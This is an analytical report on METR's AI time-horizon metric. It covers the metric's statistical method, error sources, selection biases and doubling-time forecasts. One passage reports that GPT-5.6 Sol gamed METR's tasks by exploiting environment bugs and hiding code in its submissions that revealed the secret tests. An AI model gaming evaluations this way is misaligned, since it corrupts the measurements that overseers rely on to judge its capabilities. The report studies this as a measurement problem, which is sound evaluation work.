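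*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, makes the more technical objection that the exponential trend in horizons follows almost automatically from METR's method. Its writer recovered the trend from only each model's overall score and the lengths of METR's tasks, ignoring which tasks the model had passed. METR uses a similar shortcut when a benchmark publishes only overall scores. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a typical value for β, the steepness of the success curve, and looks for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

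A METR employee, commenting on the post in a personal capacity, largely agreed about the mechanism. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly in the logarithm of their length, and models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly constant rate. Together, these two facts produce an exponential trend, and the employee also found one when using a different success curve.

The arithmetic is simple if a model completes every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Suppose the tasks range from t_min upwards over N doublings of length, with equally many tasks in each doubling. A model with horizon h then scores

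S = log₂(h/t_min)/N, and therefore h = t_min · 2^(NS).

If task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale across N doublings, each extra 1/N of score doubles the horizon. Kwa says METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so one doubling should correspond to about 7.5 percentage points of score. Lewis's figure of six points is close, given that METR's tasks are not perfectly evenly spread.

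If METR had chosen tasks of evenly spaced lengths, the scores would have changed but the horizons would not, so METR would still not have got a straight line. The table compares two invented suites, both with tasks of up to 1,000 minutes. One spaces its tasks evenly in log length, starting from 0.1 minutes, and the other spaces them evenly in length.

| Horizon | Score with tasks spread evenly in log length | Score with tasks spread evenly in length |
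|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 1% |
| 100 minutes | 75% | 10% |

If the horizon grows tenfold each year, scores on one suite rise by the same amount each year and scores on the other rise exponentially. Both suites give the same horizons, so the spacing of the tasks doesn't cause the horizon's exponential growth, but it does explain why growth in the raw scores looks so modest by comparison.

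The rest of the objection concerns the choice of scale. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* finds it somewhat circular to assume that log length is the natural scale for competence and then find that competence rises linearly in log length. The reasoning is only partly circular, because the method didn't force scores to rise steadily. If the models had stalled for a year, the horizons would have stalled too. But the steady gain METR found is on tasks arranged by the logarithm of human time, and researchers can test separately whether each step on that scale is equally hard for AI.

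### Converting human time into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian tested it with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their starting point is a variant of METR's method from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), in which all models share the same steepness β:

log-odds of success = α_j − β log₂ t.

Here α_j is the ability of model j and t is the time the task takes a human. In this formula, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replace log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a flexible curve that cannot fall as tasks get longer. They estimate how steep f is at each task length from the data, and the fitted curve converts human time to difficulty for AI.

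They also fit a fuller version based on item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, which f predicts only on average, and lets related tasks be unusually easy or hard together. It also allows for repeated runs tending to agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, while the simpler formula predicts about 60% if runs are independent.

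The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same vertical distance on METR's chart.

A flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data left out of the fit. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, combining four scoring rules with three task weightings. Both of their versions did better on average than the straight-line formula in all twelve comparisons.

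Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly of the GPT-4 generation. Some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. But for most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the middle of METR's series far more than its latest points.

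Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α_j directly. After they shifted and stretched the ability scale to fit the logarithm of METR's published horizons as closely as possible, the two series unexpectedly agreed with an R² of 0.996, a visibly closer match than their own corrected horizons gave. They attribute this to each ability estimate drawing on a model's results across all tasks, so that one flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's straight-line conversion then turns that ability into minutes.

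If the conversion does bend, METR's chart is closer to a chart of ability labelled in minutes than to a chart of true time horizons. That supports Lewis's view that the chart's straight line reflects steady gains on a scale of test performance, but it doesn't refute the exponential. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the observed exponential growth, and they recommend reading horizons alongside the conversion curve. They also assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that its human times are sound.

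### How a flat stretch can look like a burst

Let ability rise at a steady speed g, measured in the same units as difficulty. The horizon is the task length whose difficulty matches the model's ability, so f(log₂ h) rises at speed g as well, and therefore

speed of log₂ h = g / f′(log₂ h),

where f′ is the steepness of the conversion curve. Where the curve is a quarter as steep, the horizon doubles four times as fast.

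In the table below, ability rises by one unit every six months. With a straight conversion, each unit equals one doubling. The other conversion is the same except between 2 and 30 minutes, where a doubling takes only a quarter of a unit. That fraction is illustrative and doesn't come from the fitted curve.

| Month | Ability | Horizon, straight conversion | Horizon, flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
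| 0 | 0 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 12 | 2 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 18 | 3 | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 | 4 | 8 minutes | 1 hour |
| 30 | 5 | 16 minutes | 2 hours |

A forecaster who sees the last column only up to month 18 would find superexponential growth, since the horizon doubles twice in a year and then grows fifteenfold in six months. A forecaster whose data start in month 12 would find slowing growth. A single exponential through the first and last rows has a doubling time of 3.8 months, though the horizon doubles every six months outside the flat stretch.

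This mechanism probably explains little of the fast growth on METR's published chart. METR's straight-line conversion largely removes the burst, which is why its horizons follow ability so closely. Frontier models had also passed the 2-to-30-minute range by early 2025. The risk is greater for the longer tasks that METR has begun to add. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the present range ends, should follow the same straight line. A new flat or steep stretch there could coincide with the newest models, whose points matter most for judging whether the trend bends.

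Lewis suspects that a related distortion explains the acceleration that both ECI and METR's series show in 2024. METR's shortest tasks, single steps in software work, come from a different suite from most of its longer ones. If success on the longer tasks depends more sharply on ability, steady progress will look faster once models reach them. METR's raw scores do speed up at about 25%, near the boundary between the suites. ECI has a similar boundary at 2024, because benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do and contain more of the reasoning problems that new models had learned to solve.

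Lewis calls this far from conclusive, and there is some evidence against it. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* removed the shortest tasks and found that average success still fell at almost the same rate with each doubling of task length. ECI also estimates a separate sharpness for each benchmark, which should correct for the difference if the benchmarks all share the same underlying curve. We can't use the timing to settle the question, because reasoning models and tests of reasoning arrived together.

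### Fixing the quantity first

The choice of quantity can determine the shape of the growth curve even when the data and the conversion stay the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's results to estimate the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human test-takers, who also fail more often on longer tasks. For GPT-5 this estimate is 4.5 hours, where its success curve crosses the human one, while its 50% horizon in the same analysis is 2.3 hours.

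This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A comparison that penalises extra parameters gave 99% of the weight to a hyperbolic curve over an exponential one. For the 50% horizon, the same comparison slightly preferred the exponential. The reason lies in the definition. If the log-odds of success are a − b·log t for the AI model and A − B·log t for people, the curves cross where

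log t = (a − A)/(b − B).

As the AI model's success curve becomes as shallow as the human one, b approaches B and the crossing point goes to infinity. This happens if AI merely becomes as reliable as these particular people at every task length, and is separate from the argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite 50% horizon. The post acknowledges that METR's test-takers had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and that its comparison of curves is sensitive to which models it includes.

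Both quantities are valid, but they suit different questions. The human-relative one suits forecasts of when AI will outdo a given group of people, though its curve can go to infinity at a finite date. A company deciding which jobs to hand over to AI needs a horizon in hours, at the success rate the job demands. Kwa notes that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, and a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance at that level. To find out how much time AI saves, researchers have to record how long people spend on prompting, waiting and checking. For detecting a change in the pace of general improvement, an ability scale such as ECI is probably the better choice, provided the change also appears on another reasonable scale.

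Choosing what to measure has to include choosing the tasks. Kwa reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a model's time horizon means little without a stated domain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR acknowledges that revising its task suite slightly changed the quantity being estimated, and that it needs to define more clearly which tasks it wants to measure.

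A forecaster should choose what to measure and on which scale before looking at the curve. Someone who tests five independent quantities for a bend, each at the usual 5% level, has a 23% chance of finding at least one even if every trend is straight. Scales built from the same AI models are not independent, so the chance is lower, but still above the 5% the forecaster would report.

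## Checking the error in each data point

After choosing a quantity, a forecaster needs to find out how wrong each point could be and whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. METR did this for its own series in a March 2026 research note. Much of the note is about Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was the most sensitive to METR's assumptions because it had the longest horizon at the time. The table lists the main sources of error by size.

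| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Do METR's confidence intervals include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Use of public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 falls 40% without them; most models change by 5–10% | Only as part of the choice of tasks |
| Assumed success curve | Up to 35% lower with other curves | No |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower after correction, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | No |
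| Regularization mistake | Up to 20% lower after correction | METR corrected it in March 2026 |

Most of the alternatives METR tried shorten recent 50% horizons, and many of them lengthen 80% horizons. The resulting estimates generally stay inside the published intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

### The choice of tasks

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. Its software randomly resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the success curve to each resampled set. The spread of the results shows how much a horizon estimate depends on the particular tasks in the suite. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa treats the width of these intervals as real uncertainty. When METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, he wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

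A few tasks can strongly affect a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the first suite, although frontier models' horizons were in that range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered its whole fitted success curve. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, so a weakness in cybersecurity may have looked like a limit on task length.

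In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of another 53. The table gives the horizons and their 95% confidence intervals in minutes.

| Model | First suite | Revised suite | Change | Interval, first suite | Interval, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
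| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

Six of the seven new estimates are inside the old intervals. The exception is GPT-4 (1106), at 3.6 minutes against an old lower limit of 4.0. But the changes were systematic, with estimates falling for both early models and rising for all the later ones. This raised GPT-5's horizon from 16 to 59 times that of GPT-4 (1106), which shortened the estimated doubling time. Over the last step in the table, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the revision instead reduced the estimated growth from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5.

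METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this explains little of the difference. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, their horizons barely differed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

A few public tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. METR keeps about 85% of the revised suite private because developers could train their models on published tasks, deliberately or not. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, all of them public machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, where Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and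 METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task, in which case the all-task figure is legitimate but depends heavily on five tasks.

### The success curve

METR's logistic curve predicts very high success rates for strong models on short tasks, perhaps 99.9% on a one-minute task, but these models do occasionally fail such tasks. METR fits the curve by maximising the likelihood of the results. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 (ln 1,000) where the curve predicts 99.9% success, compared with 2.3 (ln 10) where it predicts 90%. A handful of failures on easy tasks therefore makes the best-fitting curve shallower.

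A shallower curve of success rate against task length falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. The horizon is 7.2 hours if β is 0.7 and 10.1 hours if β is 0.6. Tasks longer than 30 hours could have shown which steepness was right, but the revised suite had none.

To test the size of this effect, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

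METR then tried eleven other ways of estimating success rates. One keeps the logistic curve but never predicts more than 99.5% success, because people also sometimes fail trivial tasks. Several use curves with thicker tails. The simplest method averages the results on tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. The estimates for other models generally differed less.

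In cross-validation on task families left out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version beats METR's usual one on 11 of their 12 measures. Estimating a separate steepness for each model seems to add more noise than information.

These errors matter more for the latest points than for the long-run trend. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* re-estimated each horizon using only results on tasks close to that length, without assuming an overall curve. The intervals were wider but the trend was similar, because even a change of 75% to 150% in one horizon is small on a logarithmic chart that covers growth by a factor of thousands.

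### Errors in the human times

METR fits its curve as if each human time were exact. To measure the noise in these times, METR compared several people's successful timings of the same task. It estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length. In METR's noise model, averaging n timings reduces the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm to 0.78/√n, so with four timings 80% of averages should be within a factor of about 1.6.

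For tasks without usable timings, METR relies on estimates, 80% of which are within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29% of the whole suite, but it is far higher among the longest tasks. After the January revision, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the first suite. The revision added long tasks and narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but that interval leaves out errors in human times, which are now estimated for a larger share of the long tasks.

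Random errors in task lengths don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long. A model that solves them gets too much credit. The cruder of the two corrections METR tried counts every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

The other, called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds further noise on purpose. METR made 200 noisy copies of its data at each of several noise levels and fitted the horizon on every copy. It then described the result with

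horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × e^(bλ),

where λ is the amount of extra noise and λ = 1 doubles the noise variance already in the data. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates back to data without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6 this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. With only the private tasks it gives 5 hours 20 minutes.

The extrapolation is rough, because the simulated horizons at λ = 1 ranged from no change to 150% higher and nobody can check what happens when noise is removed. Still, the correction made different success curves agree better. Four curves gave adjusted horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, which suggests part of the disagreement between curves came from noise in the human times.

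METR found that the correction had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. If METR is right, noise in the task lengths has inflated only the horizons at the end of the series, which affects whether the trend appears to bend. A 36% reduction in the latest horizon equals 0.64 doublings, or about 84 days of growth at a doubling time of 131 days.

### The regularization mistake

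Until 3 March 2026, METR's software fitted its success curves with regularization, a penalty that stops fitted numbers from becoming extreme. It penalised steep curves, so all of METR's curves were slightly too shallow. A shallow curve crosses 50% at too long a task length for strong models, which succeed at most tasks in the suite, and at too short a task length for weak models, which fail most of them.

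Aigazine reported METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The 17% reduction is small compared with either interval. However, the mistake raised the estimates for the strongest models and tended to lower those for the weakest, so it made growth look faster than it was.

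### Errors that blur, shift or bend the trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, and many of METR's conventions have roughly this effect. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean of human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. METR also ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting these failures raises horizons by 28–47%. In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

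Errors that vary at random from one model to the next make curvature harder to detect, but they don't push the trend in any particular direction. METR's comparison of its old and new testing software gives an idea of their size. On the tasks of the first suite, five models' horizons changed by between 5% and 35%, some up and some down, partly because of the software and partly because of chance variation between runs. If the scatter doubles, a forecaster needs about four times as many points over the same period to measure curvature equally well.

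Errors that grow with task length are the most troublesome. In the table's scenarios, true horizons double every 131 days and human times are correct up to two hours. Beyond two hours, each further doubling of task length adds either a 25% overestimate or a 20% underestimate of human time.

| True horizon | Recorded, if long tasks are overestimated | Recorded, if long tasks are underestimated |
|---|---|---|
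| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 5 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 8 hours | 12.5 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 16 hours | 31 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Doubling time beyond 2 hours | 99 days | 193 days |

Steady exponential growth would look superexponential in the middle column and appear to level off in the last. By 16 hours the recorded lengths are wrong by a factor of two, well within the error METR found in single estimates. Errors of that size would partly average out across tasks, and would bend the trend only if the estimators tended to misjudge long tasks in the same direction.

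Kwa argues that errors related to task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time, because METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. A simple calculation supports him. If recorded lengths were correct for the shortest tasks and gradually rose to twice the true value for the longest, 13.3 doublings would be recorded as 14.3, and the estimated doubling time would be only 7% too short. But the same twofold error does much more damage if it is concentrated among the longest tasks.

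Kwa reports an objection from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if it systematically over- or underestimates their length. During that year the longest horizon rose from about one hour to more than five, and the estimates depended increasingly on untimed tasks. Kwa was writing about the first suite, before the share of long tasks with timings fell further.

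Differences in skill among the professionals who were timed could cause a similar problem. ErnestScribbler warns that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, but lacks the data to test this. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Timing people on more long tasks would be the best way to find out, but it is expensive. Four attempts at a task that takes a working week would use 160 hours of skilled labour. Doing this for sixteen such tasks would take about as much human time as METR's entire first study.

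### The limit of the yardstick

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Estimating a model's 50% horizon requires tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. The suite had hardly any tasks that the strongest models usually failed, so their horizons came from extending the curve beyond the longest tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America.

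If a model succeeds at a rate p on tasks of length t, the curve gives

h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Lee quotes David Rein of METR on the Claude Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model's 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.6. With that β, a 60% success rate on 24-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of 47 hours, and a 75% success rate gives 150 hours. There are so few long tasks that three or four more successes could raise the rate from 60% to 75%.

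Cheating makes this worse, because reviewers have to decide what counts as a success. METR's software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people check them before the results are final. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests.

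| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last results differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. Counting the runs as failures would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which would suggest that progress had stalled since February. Counting them as successes would suggest a very rapid acceleration. Discarding them isn't neutral either, because it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that could have been most informative about the horizon.

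METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence of the trend's shape. A forecaster should leave this data point out of a test for acceleration or slowdown, or at least repeat the test with each of the three values.

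### Keeping only frontier models

METR fits its trend only to frontier models. This works well for estimating when a capability first becomes available, because small, cheap models released later would otherwise lower the trend line. But it also favours models whose horizons were overestimated by chance. If three models have the same true horizon and independent errors of 0.4 in the natural logarithm, the highest of the three estimates will typically be about 40% too high. With five models, the highest will typically be nearly 60% too high.

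If the number of competing models stays constant, this bias shifts the whole series upwards without changing its slope, but if that number grows, the bias grows too. Going from one model per period to five over 2.7 years would shorten the apparent doubling time from 131 days to about 120. The effect is probably smaller in METR's data, because the models are tested on the same tasks and therefore share many of their errors.

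A series of records also cannot fall, which makes a slowdown hard to see. If no new model beat the record for a year, the series would gain no points and the fitted line would not change, even though the old pace would have produced 2.8 doublings. Overestimating a record lengthens the gap before the next one, because later models have to beat the inflated figure. Forecasters should therefore also plot the models that failed to set a record, and treat a long wait since the last record as evidence of a slowdown.

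METR also leaves some models out of the series. When it revised its suite, it omitted some older models because they had been far from the frontier and were unlikely to change the trend. It doesn't promise to cover every new model either, and in August 2026 its chart still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, which is hardest for the strongest models. If those models are missing, the remaining points could seem to level off near 16 hours even if growth continued at the same pace.

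## Putting error bars on a doubling time

Errors in individual horizons affect forecasts mainly by changing the doubling time. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of the line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons over time, so it changes whenever an error tilts that line.

### From a slope to a doubling time

On METR's revised suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 113 days.

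Suppose the first horizon estimate is 1.5 times too high and the second is too low by the same factor. The horizon then actually grew twelvefold, and its doubling time is 76 days. If both errors go the other way, the horizon grew only 2.4-fold and the doubling time is 219 days. Errors of the same size can therefore put the true doubling time 37 days below the original estimate or 106 days above it.

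The slope moves about equally far in either direction, from 2.24 per year up to 3.33 or down to 1.16. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope, so its interval extends further on the slow side. If each horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true growth could be zero and the doubling time infinite. A forecaster should therefore find the interval for the slope first and then convert its two ends.

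A published interval can still extend further on the fast side than on the slow side. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. This asymmetry arises when the slopes fitted to the resampled data are skewed towards faster growth.

### The choice of starting year

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years. The table adds the yearly growth factor, 2^(365/D), where D is the doubling time in days. METR's 95% intervals are in brackets.

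| Models since | First suite, days | Growth per year | Revised suite, days | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 3.6-fold | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 4.6-fold | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 10-fold | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The interval of 107 to 161 days covers a wide range of growth rates, from 4.8-fold to 10.7-fold a year. Over two years, the range is 23-fold to 114-fold.

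The doubling time for the whole series barely changed between suites, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, just inside the first suite's interval. That interval describes the results METR might get from an entirely new set of tasks, but about two-thirds of the revised suite came from the old one, so the change is larger than it seems.

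The January figures also predate METR's correction of its regularization mistake. The correction mainly lowered recent horizons. If the reduction grew steadily from zero in March 2023 to 20% in November 2025, the doubling time since 2023 would lengthen from 131 to about 137 days.

Newer models have roughly offset this. With data up to April 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. Poleg's *Old/New* gives the same figure for that period and 188 days for the whole series.

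A long record makes the slope less sensitive to errors in single points. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. Even a doubling time estimated from GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 alone would change only from 163 to 196 days. A sixfold error would be larger than all the growth METR measured over the 273 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But a long record gives the current pace only if the pace has stayed the same.

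Moving the start date by a few months can change the estimated doubling time a great deal. On METR's revised suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6. Growth from the March version to Claude Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of 151 days, while growth from the November version implies 116 days, because only the first window includes the eight months of almost no growth between the two versions.

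A forecaster who has seen the chart can choose between such windows, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for that choice. Suppose growth is exactly exponential with a doubling time of 131 days, and eleven evenly spaced horizons over 2.7 years have independent errors of 0.4 in the natural logarithm, as in earlier examples. The forecaster fits one line to all eleven points, one to the last seven and one to the last five, then reports the steepest. The reported slope is on average 0.21 per year too high, which corresponds to a doubling time of 118 days instead of 131. There is about a one-in-ten chance that the reported doubling time is under 100 days, which would almost never happen if the forecaster always used all eleven points.

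This kind of selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference between METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days. In the example, the last seven points would give 89 days only if their slope were more than three standard errors too steep. More likely, growth sped up around 2024, or errors in successive models tend to go in the same direction.

Kwa and colleagues faced the same choice in their early work. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, while the 2024 models alone gave about three, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models back to 2019. They still found that o3 was above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and recommended that future work formally test for a change of slope. A fair test would have to account for every date at which the analyst might have placed the change.

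The windows are easy to confuse. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for 2024–2025 and three months for 2025 alone. These are close to METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the post probably labels each window a year too late. A commenter on the post sees a different pattern at an 80% success rate, with stagnation after GPT-4, rapid improvement up to o3, and then a return to the earlier slope. If that is right, a forecaster could get almost any pace by choosing the window.

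### What the bootstrap covers

METR computes intervals for the doubling time with the same bootstrap over task families, tasks and runs that it uses for single horizons. Kwa and colleagues ran it 10,000 times, fitted a new line to the horizons each time, and took the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times as the interval.

All the models face the same tasks in each round, so they share part of the error, and that part barely changes the slope. In the two-point example, independent errors of 0.4 in each logarithm would give a 95% range of 68 to 335 days. A correlation of 0.7 between the two errors would narrow the range to 83 to 177 days. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

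The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but disputes that it is visible over shorter periods. For example, it says Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable than GPT-4, yet their intervals overlap substantially. Overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shared error widens both intervals without changing the gap between the models. But Kwa's note for METR says the error bars for such comparisons are only "a bit smaller", so the objection still seems right over a year or less.

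METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks but keeps the list of models fixed. Developers could have released different models, or the same ones at other times, and the fitted line would have had a different slope. In their projections, Malo and colleagues resample the models but not the tasks. Each method leaves out a source of error, so both sets of intervals are probably too narrow.

A bootstrap also can't sample tasks that aren't in the suite, and the choice of suite can change the estimated doubling time. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with working times estimated by annotators. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified and sixfold on METR's tasks.

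The annotators' estimates probably explain much of the difference. Kwa and colleagues counted problems in the "under 15 minutes" category as taking 3.9 minutes, but the four that METR timed took people 33 minutes on average. Estimates that are too low for easy problems shrink the horizons of weaker models and steepen the trend. Resampling the problems would not have revealed this error, because every sample would have contained it.

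Real work also differs from METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated all but the shortest tasks for 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or mistakes you can't undo. The average task had about three of these features, and each extra one lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. Success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, which is some evidence that the slope applies more widely than the horizons. But no task had more than eight of the features, and writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

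### From a doubling time to a date

An error in the doubling time usually matters much more for a long forecast than an error in the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would take eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. That date would be delayed by only 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

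Even so, a large enough error in the horizon can shift milestone dates by months. On a handful of real coding issues at METR, the code's maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors. If the same ratio held at every task length, measuring tasks in maintainers' time would delay every milestone by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months at 131 days per doubling.

For their 2025 forecast of the date when AI would reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of errors from the tasks, runs, models, human times and fitting choices, making 10,000 random changes to the data for each source. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the 2024–2025 trend instead put about half the probability in 2027 or earlier, a shift about as large as the width of the interval.

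Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. They also warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, neither of which their analysis included.

Later models were closer to the faster trend. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier models from before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight were above the line, by a median factor of 3.6, which is slightly more than a year of growth at 207 days per doubling.

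A refit to data through April 2026 forecasts a one-month horizon in September 2027 if the trend since 2023 continues, with a 90% range from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend since 2019 gives November 2028 instead. The choice of starting year therefore moves the forecast by 14 months, more than the 10-month width of that range.

In the same refit, the trend since 2023 reaches a working week in December 2026, and the trend since 2019 reaches it in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reportedly reached about a week, but that figure is second-hand. If it is right, even the faster trend was slightly too slow, though METR's new tasks make the comparison uncertain.

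### Doubt about the curve itself

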